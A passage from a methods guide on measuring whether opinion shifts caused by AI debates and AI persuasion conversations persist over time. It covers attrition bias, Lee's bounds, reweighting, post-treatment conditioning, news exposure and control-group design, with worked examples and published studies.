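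In the running example, the debate group's true average after four weeks is 49, and 40% of the effect remains. That average could come from two sets of judges, 60% whose ratings average 45 again and 40% whose ratings still average 55. If 60% of the first set and 90% of the second return, the returning judges will average 50 and the persistence ratio will be 50%. If the return rates are swapped, the returning judges will average about 48 and the ratio will be 31%. The debate group's overall return rate is 72% in the first case and 78% in the second, so it is a poor guide to the direction of the bias.

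There is hardly any evidence on whether debates make people less likely to return for a follow-up. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), participants either debated or wrote, arguing for their own side or the opposing one. About 60% of those who debated answered the follow-up, compared with 52% of those who wrote. With only 203 participants, the true rate for debaters could be anywhere from 7 points lower to 24 points higher than for writers. Debating is also more involving than judging a debate, so the result may not apply to judges.

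One form of the bias arises when researchers calculate the immediate effect from all judges but the delayed effect only from those who return. A change in who is answering can then look like fading. Suppose a debate moves half of the judges by 15 points and the other half by 5, for an average of 10, and none of the effect fades. If 60% of the first half and 90% of the second return, the delayed effect will be 9 points, and a tenth of the effect will seem to have faded. This is easy to avoid. Hackenburg and colleagues did so by calculating both effects from the same people's conversations.

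### Equal return rates can hide different people

Suppose a debate has no lasting effect. Four weeks later, 250 of the 500 judges in each group would choose answer A, but only 400 in each group return. The control group loses 50 judges from each side, mostly because they are busy. The debate group loses 80 judges who would now choose B, many of them embarrassed at having chosen A, and only 20 who would choose A. So 230 of the 400 returning judges in the debate group choose A (57.5%), compared with 200 of 400 in the control group (50%). This 7.5-point difference looks like a lasting effect, even though both groups have the same 80% return rate.

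Researchers can look for this by comparing the first verdicts of judges who returned with those of judges who didn't, separately in each group. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes a similar check, which tests whether the gap in immediate outcomes between returners and non-returners differed between people who had talked with a debunking chatbot and people in the control conditions. A difference would suggest that the groups had lost different kinds of people. Finding no difference is less informative, because the check uses only first-wave responses. Judges who later changed their minds, and stayed away for that reason, may have looked like everyone else at the first wave.

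### Why a non-significant test is not enough

Many studies simply test whether loss rates differ between groups and treat a non-significant result as reassuring. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The AI's Poker Face*, an experiment in which British participants talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The model supported one side or the other, or had no assigned position, while a control group recorded their own views without talking to it. Opinions moved toward whichever side the model supported. The shift was larger on the pro-feminist side, and opinions also moved in that direction when the model had no assigned position.

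Although the study had only one session, it lost 29% of the participants who passed the first attention check, leaving 616 of 870 in the analysis. The test for differences in loss between the four groups gave p = 0.064, and Frantzi and colleagues concluded that dropout was not systematically related to the condition.

That conclusion is too strong. A p-value of 0.064 means that if all groups had the same true loss rate, differences at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. It doesn't show that the rates were the same. If the four groups had started with equal numbers, loss rates of 24%, 27%, 31% and 35% would have produced about this p-value, and an 11-percentage-point gap can matter a great deal.

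The paper's conversation logs give better evidence about why people left. Of the 254 people lost, 107 never opened the web application, so they can't have left because of anything the model said. Another 92 opened it but never had a conversation. This makes it less likely that the model's arguments made people leave, but some may have been unwilling or unable to hold a live voice conversation, which the control group didn't have to do.

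A significant difference in loss rates can be equally misleading, because it can occur even when too few participants are lost to change the result much. In the second study of *Just the Facts* (2026), which used AI dialogues to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, loss rates differed between conditions (p = 0.002), but only 2.8% of participants were lost overall. Excluding people whose first connection to the AI system failed, the loss was 3.7% in one treatment group and about 1% in each of the other two groups. If the outcome were a yes-or-no verdict, the missing answers could change the difference between any two of these groups by at most about 5 percentage points.

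So the size of the loss matters more than the p-value, and researchers should report how much the missing judges could change the result whether or not the test is significant. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* is a good example. The researchers had planned to calculate bounds only if return rates differed significantly, but they published them anyway because the difference, though not significant, was not negligible. Another sensible approach is to repeat the analysis without the group that lost more people, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) did. In one of its studies, 7.9% of the control group dropped out, compared with 11.6% of people who received a specific warning (by coincidence, p = 0.064 again). Leaving out that warning group hardly changed the paper's combined estimate.

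### Lee's bounds

In 2009 the economist David Lee published a method for calculating how much a difference in return rates could affect a result. Suppose a study randomly assigns 500 judges to read a debate and 500 to a control group. In the debate group, 400 judges return and 224 of them (56%) endorse answer A, compared with 225 of the 450 (50%) who return in the control group. The debate appears to have a lasting effect of 6 percentage points.

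Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start. If 90% of judges return without reading the debate but only 80% return after reading it, about 10% would return only if they had not read it, or 50 of the 500 judges in each group. Those 50 are missing from the debate group's returning judges but are still among the control group's 450. A fair comparison requires removing them from the control group.

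Nobody can tell which 50 they are, so Lee's method considers the two extremes:

- If all 50 endorse A, removing them leaves 175 of 400 control judges who endorse it (43.75%). The effect is then 56 − 43.75 = 12.25 points.
- If none of the 50 endorse A, removing them leaves 225 of 400 who do (56.25%). The effect is then 56 − 56.25 = −0.25 points.

The apparent effect of 6 points therefore becomes a range from −0.25 to 12.25. Sampling error widens this range to roughly −7 to 19. When judges give ratings instead of verdicts, the researchers remove the highest or the lowest ratings from the group with the higher return rate. They remove a share equal to the difference between the return rates divided by the higher rate, which here is 10 / 90 = 11%. The result applies only to judges who would return whichever group they were in, about 80% of the total.

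*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) applies Lee's bounds to participants who dropped out during a session. Between 83% and 93% of participants finished, depending on the group. For one of the two main comparisons, the observed difference was 0.23 and the bounds were 0.05 and 0.43, so unequal dropout alone could not have reversed the direction of the difference. But with sampling error included, the range widened to −0.28 to 0.76, which is compatible with no effect or a harmful one.

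Researchers can sometimes narrow the bounds by calculating them separately for groups with different recorded traits. That was impossible in this study because 86 of the 91 people who dropped out had withdrawn through Prolific, a recruitment platform that hides the demographic data of people who withdraw. A debate study should therefore collect demographic data itself at the start and get the judges' permission to keep the data.

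### When some judges return because of the debate

Lee's method assumes monotonicity, which means that reading the debate can influence judges' decisions to return in only one direction. In the example, the debate may discourage judges from returning, but it must never bring back a judge who would otherwise have stayed away. The assumption is doubtful for debates, which could easily bore some judges and intrigue others.

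Suppose that 70% of judges would return in either case, 20% only if they had not read the debate, and 10% only if they had. The return rates are again 80% and 90%, so the researchers see the same data. But the 400 returning debate judges now include 50 who came back because of the debate, and the 450 returning control judges include 100 whom the debate would have kept away. To compare only judges who would return in either case, the researchers would have to remove those 50 from the debate group and those 100 from the control group. The effect on the judges who remain could be anywhere from −14.6 to 28.3 points.

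Under monotonicity, equal return rates mean that the same kinds of judges returned in both groups, so Lee's method removes nobody and both bounds equal the observed effect. If monotonicity is false, that estimate can be badly biased with nothing in the bounds to show it. In the earlier example, where 400 judges returned in each group, the method would give a lasting effect of exactly 7.5 points when the true effect was zero. Narrow bounds are therefore convincing only if there is reason to believe that the debate affected return in one direction, or that few judges were lost.

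### Worst-case bounds

Researchers can bound the effect without assuming anything about who left by filling in the missing verdicts in the most extreme ways. In the example, if all 100 missing verdicts in the debate group would have been for B, 224 of its 500 judges endorse A (44.8%). If all would have been for A, 324 do (64.8%). The control group's 50 missing verdicts give a range from 45% to 55%. The effect could therefore be anywhere from 44.8 − 55 = −10.2 points to 64.8 − 45 = 19.8 points.

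These bounds apply to all 1,000 judges and assume only that each missing judge would have chosen one of the two answers. The width of the range is always the sum of the two groups' loss rates, here 20 + 10 = 30 points. A study that loses 3% of each group has a range of 6 points, which is often narrow enough to be useful. A study that loses a third of each group has a range of 67 points, which is useless for an effect of the size that persuasion experiments usually find.

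### Reweighting by the probability of return

If the loss of judges depends on recorded traits, researchers can estimate each judge's probability of returning and weight each returning judge by one divided by that probability. A judge with a 50% chance of returning then counts twice, for themselves and for a similar judge who stayed away.

Suppose that, at the first wave, 300 of the 500 debate judges chose A and 200 chose B. Of those who chose A, 270 return (90%) and 198 of them still endorse it. Of those who chose B, 130 return (65%) and 26 of them now endorse A. In total, 224 of the 400 returning judges endorse A, or 56%, as before. But judges who first chose B are underrepresented among those who return, so each of them should count as 1 / 0.65 = 1.54 judges, while the others count as 1 / 0.9 = 1.11. The weighted share that endorses A is (198 × 1.11 + 26 × 1.54) / 500, or 52%. If return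 in the control group did not depend on the first verdict, the control share stays at 50%, and the estimated lasting effect falls from 6 points to 2.

Weighting each returning judge by the inverse of their probability of returning works if judges with the same recorded traits would give the same delayed verdicts on average, whether or not they return. Each kind of judge must also have a reasonable chance of returning. If only one in twenty members of a small group returns, that judge will count as twenty, and the estimate will depend heavily on a single opinion.

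*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used this method after finding no effect at a one-week follow-up. Participants who had talked with a bot representing the opposing political side were somewhat less likely to return than the control group, so attrition might have hidden an effect. The researchers estimated each participant's probability of returning from their group, age, gender, political extremity, recruitment cohort and initial warmth toward the other side. Weighting the 924 people who returned, out of 1,104, left the estimated effect essentially unchanged, which suggests that differences in these traits were not hiding an effect. However, the researchers did not include how participants felt right after the conversation. In a debate study, the first verdict and the size of the immediate shift are probably the most important traits to include, because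 they are the recorded measures closest to the delayed verdict.

### Sensitivity analysis

Reweighting assumes that missing judges are like similar judges who returned, and worst-case bounds allow them to be as different as possible. Sensitivity analysis is a middle option that estimates how different the missing judges would have to be to change the conclusion.

If the missing control judges in the example would have split evenly, like those who returned, the size of the effect depends on how the 100 missing debate judges would have answered. The effect is 6 points if 56% of them would have endorsed A, the same share as among the returning debate judges. It is 4 points at 46%, 2 points at 36%, and zero at 26%.

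Someone then has to decide whether 26% is plausible, which can't be determined from the data. It would be a large difference if most judges missed the second session because they were on holiday, but less surprising if many of them had complained about the debate. The researchers should choose the range of plausible differences before they see the delayed verdicts. Otherwise, they could end the range just short of the value at which their result disappears.

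### Five to ten months later: Hackenburg and colleagues

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up of any AI persuasion experiment described so far. They invited back everyone who had been persuaded, or had served as a control, in four experiments. The median delay was 10 months for the first two experiments, 5 months for the third and 4.5 months for the fourth. In the first three, which measured political attitudes, 2,782 of the 4,055 people in the original analysis (about 69%) rated their issues again.

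The AI systems retained 14% of their effect, while the human persuaders retained only 5%, falling from 7.3 points to 0.4. The human figure is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the delayed effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so the humans could have kept up to about a quarter of their effect. The AI systems were still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). In the fourth experiment, which asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, neither the AI system nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision at the follow-up.

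Hackenburg and colleagues report that return rates in the first three experiments did not differ between people who had talked with an AI system and people who had talked with a human. The AI systems' advantage over humans also remained after reweighting and bounding. The return rates for each condition and the adjusted estimates are in the supplement, not the main text.

These checks support the claim that AI systems were still more persuasive than humans. They are less relevant to the 14% persistence ratio, because that ratio compares the AI group with the control group, while the reported checks compare the AI group with the human persuaders. The retained effect is only 1.9 points, so if attrition had shifted the delayed difference between the AI and control groups by one point, the true ratio would be either 7% or 22%, depending on the direction of the shift.

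Equal return rates are less surprising here than in most studies because participants could take part several times, with a new random assignment each time, and had about four conversations each on average. Someone who had talked with an AI system about one issue and a human about another would return for both or for neither. This protects the comparison between conditions, because each such person contributes to more than one of them. We can't tell from this whether the effects lasted equally well among the 31% who did not return.

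If the bounds for the follow-up used Lee's method, they would be narrow whenever return rates were nearly equal, regardless of which people returned. The paper did use that method for dropout during the original sessions, which ranged from 3.5% to 5.0%. In the first two experiments, fewer people dropped out of the AI and control groups than out of conversations with humans, but the AI systems' advantage remained positive within the bounds. The researchers also did not preregister the follow-up, so they had not committed to these analyses in advance.

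### Two weeks later: a study of moral judgments

A much smaller experiment had a better return rate. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 participants in Hong Kong rate eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). The participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, they talked about a neutral subject such as cats and dogs. They rated each scenario again after its conversation, and 47 of the 53 rated all eight once more 14 to 16 days later.

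Teng and colleagues compared the six people who did not return with the 47 who did and found no significant difference in initial ratings (p = 0.90), age (p = 0.21) or gender (p = 0.687). With only six people in one group, these tests had little power. A difference in initial ratings would have had to be about one full point, or 1.2 standard deviations, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The six were on average 2.3 years older, but the true difference could be anything from about one year younger to six years older. The comparison also left out how far the chatbot had shifted each person's view, the variable most likely to be related to lasting change.

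The high return rate is more reassuring than the tests. For scenarios where the chatbot argued for leniency, the 47 people who returned gave ratings that were on average 0.67 points lower at the follow-up than at the start. If the six missing people had gone back to their initial ratings, the average fall would still have been 0.60 points. Their ratings would have had to rise by more than 5 points on average to cancel the fall, which is impossible for people who start at around 7.5 on a scale that ends at 9.

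Regression to the mean is a bigger problem for this study than attrition. The chatbot always argued for movement toward the middle of the scale, which is where extreme ratings tend to go anyway. Teng and colleagues found that ratings for control scenarios that started above 5 also fell between the second and third measurements (p = 0.005). They conclude that the persuasion lasted independently of this effect, but the fall in control ratings weakens their further claim that the chatbot's influence grew over the two weeks. On their main index of persuasion, the score for persuaded scenarios rose from 0.087 to 0.158, but the control score rose too, so the difference between them increased only from 0.107 to 0.128.

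### Keeping the judges

Getting judges to return is better than any correction for their absence. Teng and colleagues had a return rate of 89% for a follow-up that took about three minutes. They told participants about it before the experiment, emailed the link on day 14 with a WhatsApp reminder, and phoned anyone who had not answered by the next day. We cannot tell which of these measures kept the return rate that high, and the participants were students at one university, who are probably easier to reach than an online panel.

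A short second session also limits what researchers can ask. A question-only session might take a minute or two, while one with a fresh transcript and several recall prompts could take 15 minutes. Researchers who need the longer session could ask for the delayed verdict first, if the design allows it, so that judges who quit halfway have still answered the main question.

Paying part of the fee only after judges complete the second session gives them a reason to return even if they disliked the debate or regret their verdict. The payment must not depend on which answer they give or on whether it matches their first. Money may also bring back judges who have no interest in the question and answer carelessly, so the second session needs an attention check.

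Researchers should send all groups the same number of reminders, at the same intervals and with the same wording. If they follow up more persistently with the debate group because its results are more interesting, they may bring back reluctant judges in that group but not in the control group. The return rates might then look more equal even though the groups have become less comparable. Anyone who telephones judges should not know which group each judge is in.

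Researchers should also ask people to commit to both sessions before assigning them to groups. Those who refuse are then missing from both groups, which makes the sample less representative but doesn't bias the comparison. In the first study of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 36 people dropped out before randomisation and 21 afterwards, and only the loss of those 21 could have made the groups different. Because people may agree to return and then not do so, a stricter version would give everyone a short, unrelated survey, invite them to another a week later, and assign only those who come back. This costs more and selects unusually reliable people, who may keep a verdict for longer or shorter than most.

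Some judges will still be missing, and it can be worth spending a lot to reach a few of them. In the example with 100 missing debate judges, the researchers could choose 40 at random and offer them a much larger payment to answer one question by telephone. If 36 answer and 14 endorse A, the estimated endorsement rate among the missing judges is about 39%, and the estimate for the whole debate group falls from 56% to about 53%. With only 36 answers the correction is rough, but it is based on missing judges' own answers. The researchers would need to follow up with the control group in the same way.

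## News, searching and conversation between the two judgments

Between the two judgments, judges read the news, look things up and talk to other people. Some of this would have happened anyway, and some happens because of the debate. Comparing the judges with a control group removes most of the first kind of influence but none of the second.

### News that reaches both groups

Suppose that in the third week of the running example, a television documentary raises every judge's rating by 6 points. The debate group then averages 55 at the second wave instead of 49, and the control group averages 51 instead of 45. The difference between the groups is still 4 points, and the persistence ratio is still 40%. Without the control group, the researchers would see an average of 55 both times and conclude that the debate's effect had not faded.

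This subtraction works for group averages but not for individual verdicts. Some judges will cross the dividing line at 50 because of the documentary, and their verdicts will count as flips. A developer shouldn't necessarily treat those flips as noisy labels, because the judges may have learned something.

News can also change how much of the debate's effect survives. Suppose the documentary is so convincing that every judge moves halfway from their current rating to 100. The debate group goes from 49 to 74.5 and the control group from 45 to 72.5, so the difference shrinks to 2 points and the ratio to 20%. The debate now matters less to the judges' view, though they have forgotten no more of it. Or suppose the documentary mentions Concorde and reminds the debate group of a forgotten argument, as a fresh transcript can. If it adds 8 points in the debate group and 4 in the control group, the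 ratio rises to 80%. Both ratios are correct for the month of the study, but neither is a good forecast for a month with different news.

The subtraction also fails if judges in the debate group talk to judges in the control group. If these conversations raise the control group's average by one point, the measured ratio falls from 40% to 30%. Such conversations are unlikely among strangers on an online panel, but quite possible among students on the same course.

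### Searching that the debate causes

Four causal paths lead to the delayed verdict:

- The debate changes what a judge believes, and some of that change lasts.
- The debate makes a judge curious enough to look up a claim or argue about it with a friend, and what the judge learns changes the verdict.
- News reaches the judge whether or not the judge has read the debate.
- A judge's interest in the subject makes searching more likely, and also goes along with particular views about the answer.

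The difference between the debate and control groups includes both the lasting change in belief and the effect of any searching that the debate caused. Suppose 50% of the debate group look up the question during the four weeks, compared with 20% of the control group, and that looking it up raises a judge's rating by 5 points. The extra searching contributes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points to the 4-point difference. The judges retained only the other 2.5 points, which is 25% of the original effect instead of 40%. If looking it up instead lowers ratings by 5 points, perhaps because the answer is false, the judges retained 5.5 points and the extra searching offset 1.5 of them.

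The 40% figure is more relevant to concerns about AI systems shifting public opinion, because people outside experiments can search too. The 25% figure better measures how much of the debate's influence stayed with the judges without further help.

### Why researchers shouldn't drop the judges who searched

Whether judges look things up after a debate depends partly on the debate itself. Excluding those who say they did, to isolate what judges retained, therefore makes the two groups different.

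Suppose half of the judges are interested in aviation. Without the debate, the interested judges would average 55 at the second wave and the others 35. The debate has a lasting effect of 4 points on everyone, and searching has no effect. Uninterested judges never search. Of the interested ones, 20% search in the control group and 60% in the debate group.

If there are 500 judges in each group, dropping the searchers leaves 200 interested and 250 uninterested judges in the control group, with an average of 43.9, and 100 interested and 250 uninterested judges in the debate group, with an average of 44.7. The difference between the groups falls from 4 points to 0.8, so only 8% of the original 10-point effect seems to remain. If the interested judges had averaged 35 and the others 55, 72% of the effect would have appeared to remain after the same exclusion.

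Statistical adjustment doesn't solve this. The researchers could compare searchers with searchers and non-searchers with non-searchers, then average the two differences, weighted by the number of judges in each group. In the first version of the example, that gives about 1.5 points, or 15%.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain this problem in general terms. They show that the bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and that it can arise even if the variable used to sort people has no effect on the outcome. They also found that 35 of 75 articles with experiments (46.7%), published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, excluded people or adjusted the results using something that the treatment could have affected.

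Their own experiment shows how misleading this can be. They gave 1,234 people a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado Supreme Court justice, and asked how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. For a random group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible U.S. Supreme Court nominee. This endorsement lowered support by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Participants then placed Eid on a scale from liberal to conservative. Among people who placed her close to themselves, the endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 points, and among the rest it seemed to lower it by 0.46. The endorsement had made Eid look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her were more conservative in the endorsement group than in the control group. The 0.26-point increase therefore came from a comparison largely between conservatives and moderates.

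Excluding judges who searched can bias the comparison even if search rates are equal in the two groups, because different kinds of judges may search in each group. For the same reason, equal return rates don't rule out bias from attrition.

Researchers can safely adjust for interest in the subject if they measure it before the debate, but this doesn't correct for traits they didn't measure. Matthew Blackwell and his co-authors also point out that questions asked before a treatment can change how people respond to it, while questions asked afterwards may pick up the treatment's effects. A neutral question about several subjects, only one of which is aviation, should reduce the first risk.

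### When the opposing argument comes later

Experiments on framing show how later information can interact with an earlier message. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasises some considerations over others, such as the costs of a policy rather than its fairness. In experiments published by Dennis Chong and James Druckman in 2010, people first read a frame for or against a policy, such as limits on urban sprawl, and often read an opposing one days or weeks later. The later message usually had more influence because the effect of the first had faded, except among people who had formed a strong opinion at the start. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman likewise find that people motivated to form strong opinions tend to defend them against opposing frames, at least under some conditions.

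These participants read only what the researchers gave them. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, randomly varied whether people could choose their own information between the two messages. Their 547 participants took part in four weekly sessions about American health care. In the first, some read two articles arguing that universal government coverage would reduce inequality, and others read two arguing that it would cost too much. In the last, each group read two articles from the opposing side. In the two middle sessions, participants read one of the following:

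- eight articles on unrelated subjects
- four unrelated articles and four that repeated the first argument
- whatever they chose in 15 minutes from a site with 35 articles, of which four used the first argument, four the opposing one, six other health care arguments, and the rest had nothing to do with health care.

Participants rated their support for universal coverage from 1 to 7 in the first and last sessions. The gap in this table is the average rating of those who read the supportive articles first minus the average rating of those who read the critical ones first.

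| Middle sessions | Supportive articles first | Critical articles first | Gap at first | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles | 5.43, then 4.47 | 3.75, then 5.35 | 1.68 | −0.88 |
| First argument repeated | 5.63, then 5.40 | 3.50, then 3.82 | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Free choice | 5.56, then 5.19 | 3.74, then 3.95 | 1.82 | 1.24 |

Participants who received no relevant information in between ended up on the side of the last articles they read. When participants could choose their own information, 68% of the initial gap remained even after they had read the opposing articles, nearly as much as when the researchers repeated the first argument. Druckman and his co-authors attribute this to people looking for information that supports their existing opinions.

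The researchers assigned the opportunity to search at random, so this comparison avoids the problem of dropping searchers. (Montgomery and colleagues criticise two other analyses in the study, which adjusted for how people had searched earlier.) But the final ratings came after the opposing articles, so the 68% reflects resistance to a new message as well as persistence of the old one. The groups were also small, averaging about 50 people each.

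A debate judge hears both sides at once, so the closest comparison is with participants who read one supportive and one critical article in the first session and nothing further on health care in the last. Their average support hardly changed over the four sessions, whether they read unrelated articles in between (4.88, then 4.98) or could choose their own (4.67, then 4.52). Searching may still matter after a balanced debate, because if supporters looked for supportive articles and opponents for critical ones, the two groups could have moved apart without changing the average. A debate study should therefore check whether the spread of ratings grows between waves, and whether it grows more in the debate group than in the control group.

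### A follow-up during an election campaign

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested whether persuasion lasted on a subject that was constantly in the news. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people talked with an AI system that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before the conversation, immediately after, and more than a month later, when 84% returned. Lin and colleagues report that slightly more than a third of the original effect remained.

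That figure comes from a regression and is not a persistence ratio as defined earlier. The regression predicts each person's change from the start to the follow-up from their change during the conversation, adjusting for their initial rating. The slope for candidate preference was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44), so someone who moved 10 points more than another person during the conversation had, on average, moved 3.4 points more from the start a month later. When the researchers assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their initial rating, the slope fell to 0.25.

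Lin and colleagues chose this method because it needs fewer people to detect persistence than a comparison between the two groups. They acknowledge that it is correlational, but argue that confounding is unlikely because the first two ratings were only about eight minutes apart. Momentary error is a more serious problem. The first rating after the conversation also reflects a person's stable opinion, which the initial rating measured imperfectly, so it helps to predict the follow-up even if the conversation had no lasting effect. With the variances of the running example, the slope for the debate group would be 0.27 if nothing persisted, 0.42 if 40% persisted and 0.64 if everything did. The simulations supporting the method include momentary error only in the follow-up rating, so this bias could not appear in them. The bias in the real data may be smaller or larger, depending on how much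 of the movement during the conversation was error.

Comparing people who had talked with the pro-Harris system to people who had talked with the pro-Trump system avoids the problem, because momentary errors average out across both groups. By this measure, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups had differed by only about 3 points right after the conversation, so less than a point remained. "About a third" is therefore best read as a rough estimate with an uncertain lower end.

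Campaign news that moved both groups equally cancels out of this comparison. To find out whether the news also changed how long the effect lasted, Lin and colleagues asked people at the follow-up how closely they had followed news about the candidates in the past month, on a scale from 0 to 100. They found no clear evidence that it did. For candidate preference, the slope was 0.003 lower for each extra point of attention (p = 0.16), which adds up to 0.3 over the whole scale, nearly as large as the average slope. The data are thus compatible both with news making no difference and with news eliminating most of the effect among people who followed it closely. The only significant result was in the opposite direction, with the effect on Harris supporters' intention to vote lasting slightly longer among those who followed the news more (p = 0.036). This could easily be chance, since several outcomes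 were tested.

Lin and colleagues also asked people to describe what they remembered of the conversation. The slope for candidate preference was 0.17 higher among those who recalled anything, but the confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.40. Attention to the news and recall both come after the conversation and may partly result from it, so even clear differences between these groups would not have shown that news or memory caused the effect to last.

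### Staggered start dates

If every judge starts in the same week, the study measures persistence over one particular month. Researchers can instead randomly assign judges to different starting weeks, with a debate group and a control group in each. The average ratio then reflects a wider range of news, and any single event falls between the two verdicts for only some of the judges.

Suppose eight sets of judges start one week apart, each set judges again four weeks later, and a court ruling on the question comes out between the week 6 and week 7 sessions. The judges who started in weeks 3 to 6 hear about it between their two verdicts. Those who started in weeks 1 and 2 have already finished, and those who start in weeks 7 and 8 may know about it before the debate. If the ratio is similar for all of them, the ruling probably had little effect on persistence.

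This is a weak test unless the study is very large. With 400 judges in the debate group and 400 in the control group, the ruling would fall between the two verdicts for only half of each group. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the ruling would have to change the delayed difference by about 8 points, twice the whole delayed effect in the running example. Staggering is therefore more useful for averaging over events than for measuring the effect of any one.

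Staggering the judges' start dates makes the study only slightly less realistic, but it takes longer and works less well near an election. Judges who start later are closer to voting day and may have firmer opinions, so a difference between early and late starters could come from the approaching vote rather than from any particular piece of news.

### Obscure questions and news logs

Choosing questions that the media rarely cover reduces the influence of news on both groups. Framing researchers often do this, and Druckman and colleagues mention the regulation of hog farms as an example. They accept that it makes cause and effect clearer, but object that in most political debates people keep hearing messages after the first one. An effect that lasts a month on hog farms might not last a week on immigration, where judges meet opposing arguments every day. It could also last longer, if judges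 mostly choose to read their own side. Judges can still look up a rarely covered topic such as Concorde in a minute, and a strange question may make them more curious.

For questions in the news, researchers can keep a log of relevant coverage. Druckman and colleagues counted about five articles a week on health care reform in the main section of the *New York Times* during their study, compared with 16 in the same period a year earlier. Midway through the study, a federal judge ruled a central part of the new health care law unconstitutional. Druckman and colleagues measured whether participants knew about the ruling and found no evidence that it had affected the results.

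Keeping a log of news published between the two judgments does not make the study less realistic, because the judges never see it, but it records what the media published and not what the judges read. Researchers can also misuse the log to explain away awkward results, since something relevant to a contested political question happens nearly every week. They should decide in advance what counts as a major event and how they will analyse the results if one occurs.

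### Asking about exposure

Like recall prompts, questions about what judges have read, looked up or discussed belong after the delayed verdict, and in the last wave if there are several. A judge who hears them earlier may search before the next wave.

Judges' answers about searching are useful, but they are a poor basis for excluding anyone. The researchers can compare the share of judges who searched in each group, just as they compare verdicts. If 50% searched in the debate group and 20% in the control group, the debate probably caused much of the difference. This assumes that both groups report their searching equally well. They may not, because a judge who remembers the debate may also remember looking it up.

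When the debate is about a contested political question, nearly every judge will say they have seen something about it between the two judgments. For these debates, it works better to ask specific questions, such as whether the judge has heard about a particular ruling or checked a claim from the debate.

### Encouraging judges to search or not to search

To learn what searching does to the delayed verdict, researchers can influence it at random. They might ask half of the debate group to look up the question during the four weeks and ask the other half not to. Some judges will ignore the request, so the researchers compare everyone they asked to search with everyone they asked not to, whatever each judge actually did. Suppose 70% of the first half search and 20% of the second, and the first half's average rating is 2.5 points higher. Then

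effect of searching = 2.5 / (0.70 − 0.20) = 5 points

We need this number to separate the effect of searching from what judges retained. With 400 judges in each half, however, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 11 points.

The calculation assumes that the request changes the verdict only by changing whether judges search. This is doubtful, because the request also makes judges think about the debate again. The calculation also assumes that no judge does the opposite of what the researchers ask, and its result applies only to judges who would search only if asked. Searching on request may also differ from searching out of curiosity, since a judge given a task might read both sides more dutifully.

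Druckman and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by having people search in the laboratory, where the researchers could see what each person read. But the setting was artificial, because participants had a prepared set of articles and 15 minutes with little else to do. Asking judges to avoid information at home is more realistic in some ways, but it is practical only for obscure questions. A judge can easily go four weeks without reading about supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, but avoiding information about an election would mean giving up the news and most conversations about politics. The few judges who managed that would no longer live like the voters whose opinions the study is meant to explain.

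## Control groups and what each one subtracts

A control group removes a confound only if the confound affects it and the debate group equally. The possible control groups differ in how much of the debate group's experience they share.

The running example has had one control group so far, and the table below adds three. Its figures are for a case in which the debate group's views fell back to 47 over the four weeks, but memory of the first verdict raised their delayed ratings to 49. Every group's average prior rating is 45.

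| Group | At the first wave | Average afterwards | At the second wave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (D) | Reads the debate | 55 | Answers | 49 |
| No-debate control (C) | Reads nothing | 45 | Answers | 45 |
| Neutral reading (N) | Reads a debate on another subject | 46 | Answers | 45 |
| Late verdict (L) | Reads the debate | Not asked | Answers | 47 |
| Late reading (R) | Reads nothing | Not asked | Reads the debate, then answers | 55 |

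### The no-debate control

lasting difference = D₂ − C₂ = 49 − 45 = 4

The difference between the two groups excludes the effects of news that moves both equally and of any general tendency to answer differently the second time. It still includes the effects of any searching that the debate prompted and of one group losing more judges than the other.

Subtracting the control group's average doesn't remove the effect of copying either, even though control judges also copy their earlier ratings. If a quarter of each group copies, the debate group averages 49 instead of 47, while the control group averages 45 with or without copying. This happens because copying preserves a difference that the debate created, and the control group has no such difference.

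The control group has to answer at both waves. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* defines a persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion between people who had a persuasive conversation and a control group who did not. The one-month follow-up covered conversations with GPT-4o in the first of the paper's three experiments, where 36% of the immediate effect remained for the first conversation and 42% for the second. The researchers estimated this using only people who gave their opinion at both waves, so a change in who answered can't explain the decline.

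The main text leaves the full follow-up results to the supplement and does not describe how the researchers measured the control group at recontact. If the control group rated the issues again, the effects of a month of shared news would cancel out in the comparison. If the researchers reused its original ratings, any drift in public opinion would be counted as fading or persistence of the AI system's effect. With an immediate effect of 10 points, a one-point drift toward the AI system's side would raise the ratio of the later effect to the immediate one by 10 percentage points. The experiment balanced left-wing and right-wing positions, so a general drift to the left or right would at least partly cancel out.

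### Neutral reading or conversation

Judges in the debate group also spend several minutes reading an argument between AI systems, which might change their ratings whatever the argument is about. In the table, reading any debate makes judges briefly readier to call an answer likely, which raises ratings by one point. The neutral-reading group shares this effect, so subtracting its average leaves the effect of the debate's content:

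persistence ratio = (D₂ − N₂) / (D₁ − N₁) = (49 − 45) / (55 − 46) = 0.44

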